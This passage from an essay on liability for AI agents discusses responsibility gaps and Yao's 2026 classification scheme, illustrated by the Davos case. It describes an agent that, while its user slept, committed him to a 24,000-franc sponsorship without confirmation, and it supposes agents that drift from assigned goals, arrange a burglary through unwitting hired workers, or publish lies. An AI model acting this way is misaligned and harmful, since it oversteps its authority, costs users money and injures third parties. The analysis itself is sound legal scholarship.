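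The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, which asked who could be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. The programmers might have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

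AI agents can also create a gap in responsibility by spreading a task among people. Krook discusses agents that hire humans through online labour platforms. Such an agent could arrange a burglary by paying one person to photograph a loading bay, another to collect a uniform and a third to drive a van. All three may believe they are running an ordinary errand, and the law would generally treat people who unknowingly take part in a crime as innocent. In the Bank of New England case, the knowledge was scattered among employees of one company, whereas here the only complete account of the plan may be in the agent's records.

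The usual reply is that the decision to deploy fills the responsibility gap. Matthias's argument concerns control over a particular action, but people control whether to release a machine, what it can reach and when to switch it off. They may also know that it is unpredictable, which is a reason for caution. Someone who drives with their eyes shut can't foresee which pedestrian they will hit, but people would still blame them. Likewise, although Sparrow's commanding officer did not pick the target, somebody chose to send a weapon that might pick the wrong one.

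This reply works well when the danger was foreseeable and the decision careless, as California alleges of OpenAI's test, but it is less complete when the decision was reasonable. If a developer tested an agent thoroughly, set sensible limits on it and had good reason to expect far more benefit than harm, a later injury may be nobody's fault.

That result also occurs without AI. A careful surgeon may lose a patient, and a well-made bridge may fall in an earthquake that no engineer would have planned for. Agents trouble people because the harmful act can look like a wrong that some person must have committed. An agent that publishes lies about someone does what a malicious writer would do, even though there may be no malicious person behind it. The victim can still reasonably expect the company to explain what happened, withdraw the lies and pay for the damage, and the law can require all of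 this without finding anyone to blame. Sparrow's argument is stronger in war, where people may feel that compensation is no substitute for holding someone responsible for the killing.

The reply also doesn't settle whether the developer's, the deployer's or the user's decision matters. If each blames the others, the gap returns as what Krook calls the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual seems responsible.

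### The sponsorship in Davos

A proposal from June 2026 would settle this by examining how the person and the agent worked together. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, distinguishes three kinds of interaction and links each to existing American law:

- **Tool use:** the person controls every step, so ordinary product law applies.
- **Joint planning:** the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors or on professional advice.
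- **Drift:** the agent abandons the person's goal for one that nobody gave it. The user is not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would use the agent's log to classify a harmful step. It would check whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or actions connected that goal to the step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding.

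Yao tests the scheme on an incident the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

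The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, so Yao classifies the case as joint planning rather than drift. Heyneman controlled the agent's goal but not its methods, as a client does with an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. Responsibility would then depend on the design. If the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, the developer, the deployer or the company that supplied the tool might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given it general authority to make contracts, he would bear part of the fault.

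This division of liability is sensible in the Davos case. The agent could have asked for confirmation in one message, and someone who asks for meetings doesn't expect to become a sponsor. But the law on contractors doesn't produce this result by itself. It holds a human contractor liable for their own wrongdoing, and here there is no human contractor. Yao assigns the liability to the company that equipped the agent, which is a choice about who ought to pay. Gabison and Xian instead assume that the principal has enough control over the agent for the rules on employers to apply. If the same agent can count as a contractor or an employee, the comparison with human work can't settle who is liable.

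The scheme also depends on identifying a harmful step. In Davos, that step was the agreement to pay. The purchasing agent's 400 orders include no such step, because each served the clinics' goal, was within the agent's permissions and was too small to seem risky. A court could classify every order correctly and still miss the shortage. To catch it, the court would have to apply the test to the weekend's orders as a whole, and Yao gives no rule for when to do that.

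The accompanying standard for developers comes closer to dealing with the problem. Besides confirmation before high-risk actions, it calls for honest signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. These checks may include a limit on the number of actions, which could have stopped the orders. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirming everything, as Anthropic's testers did, and that the framework has not been tested against real judgments.

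It also relies on evidence that a likely defendant controls. If a developer or deployer keeps poor logs, it might be impossible to find out where a run went wrong. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. That would give companies a reason to keep good records and would cost a careful company little. Courts already draw such conclusions when a party destroys documents. An agent's log is also much easier to preserve than a bank teller's memory.
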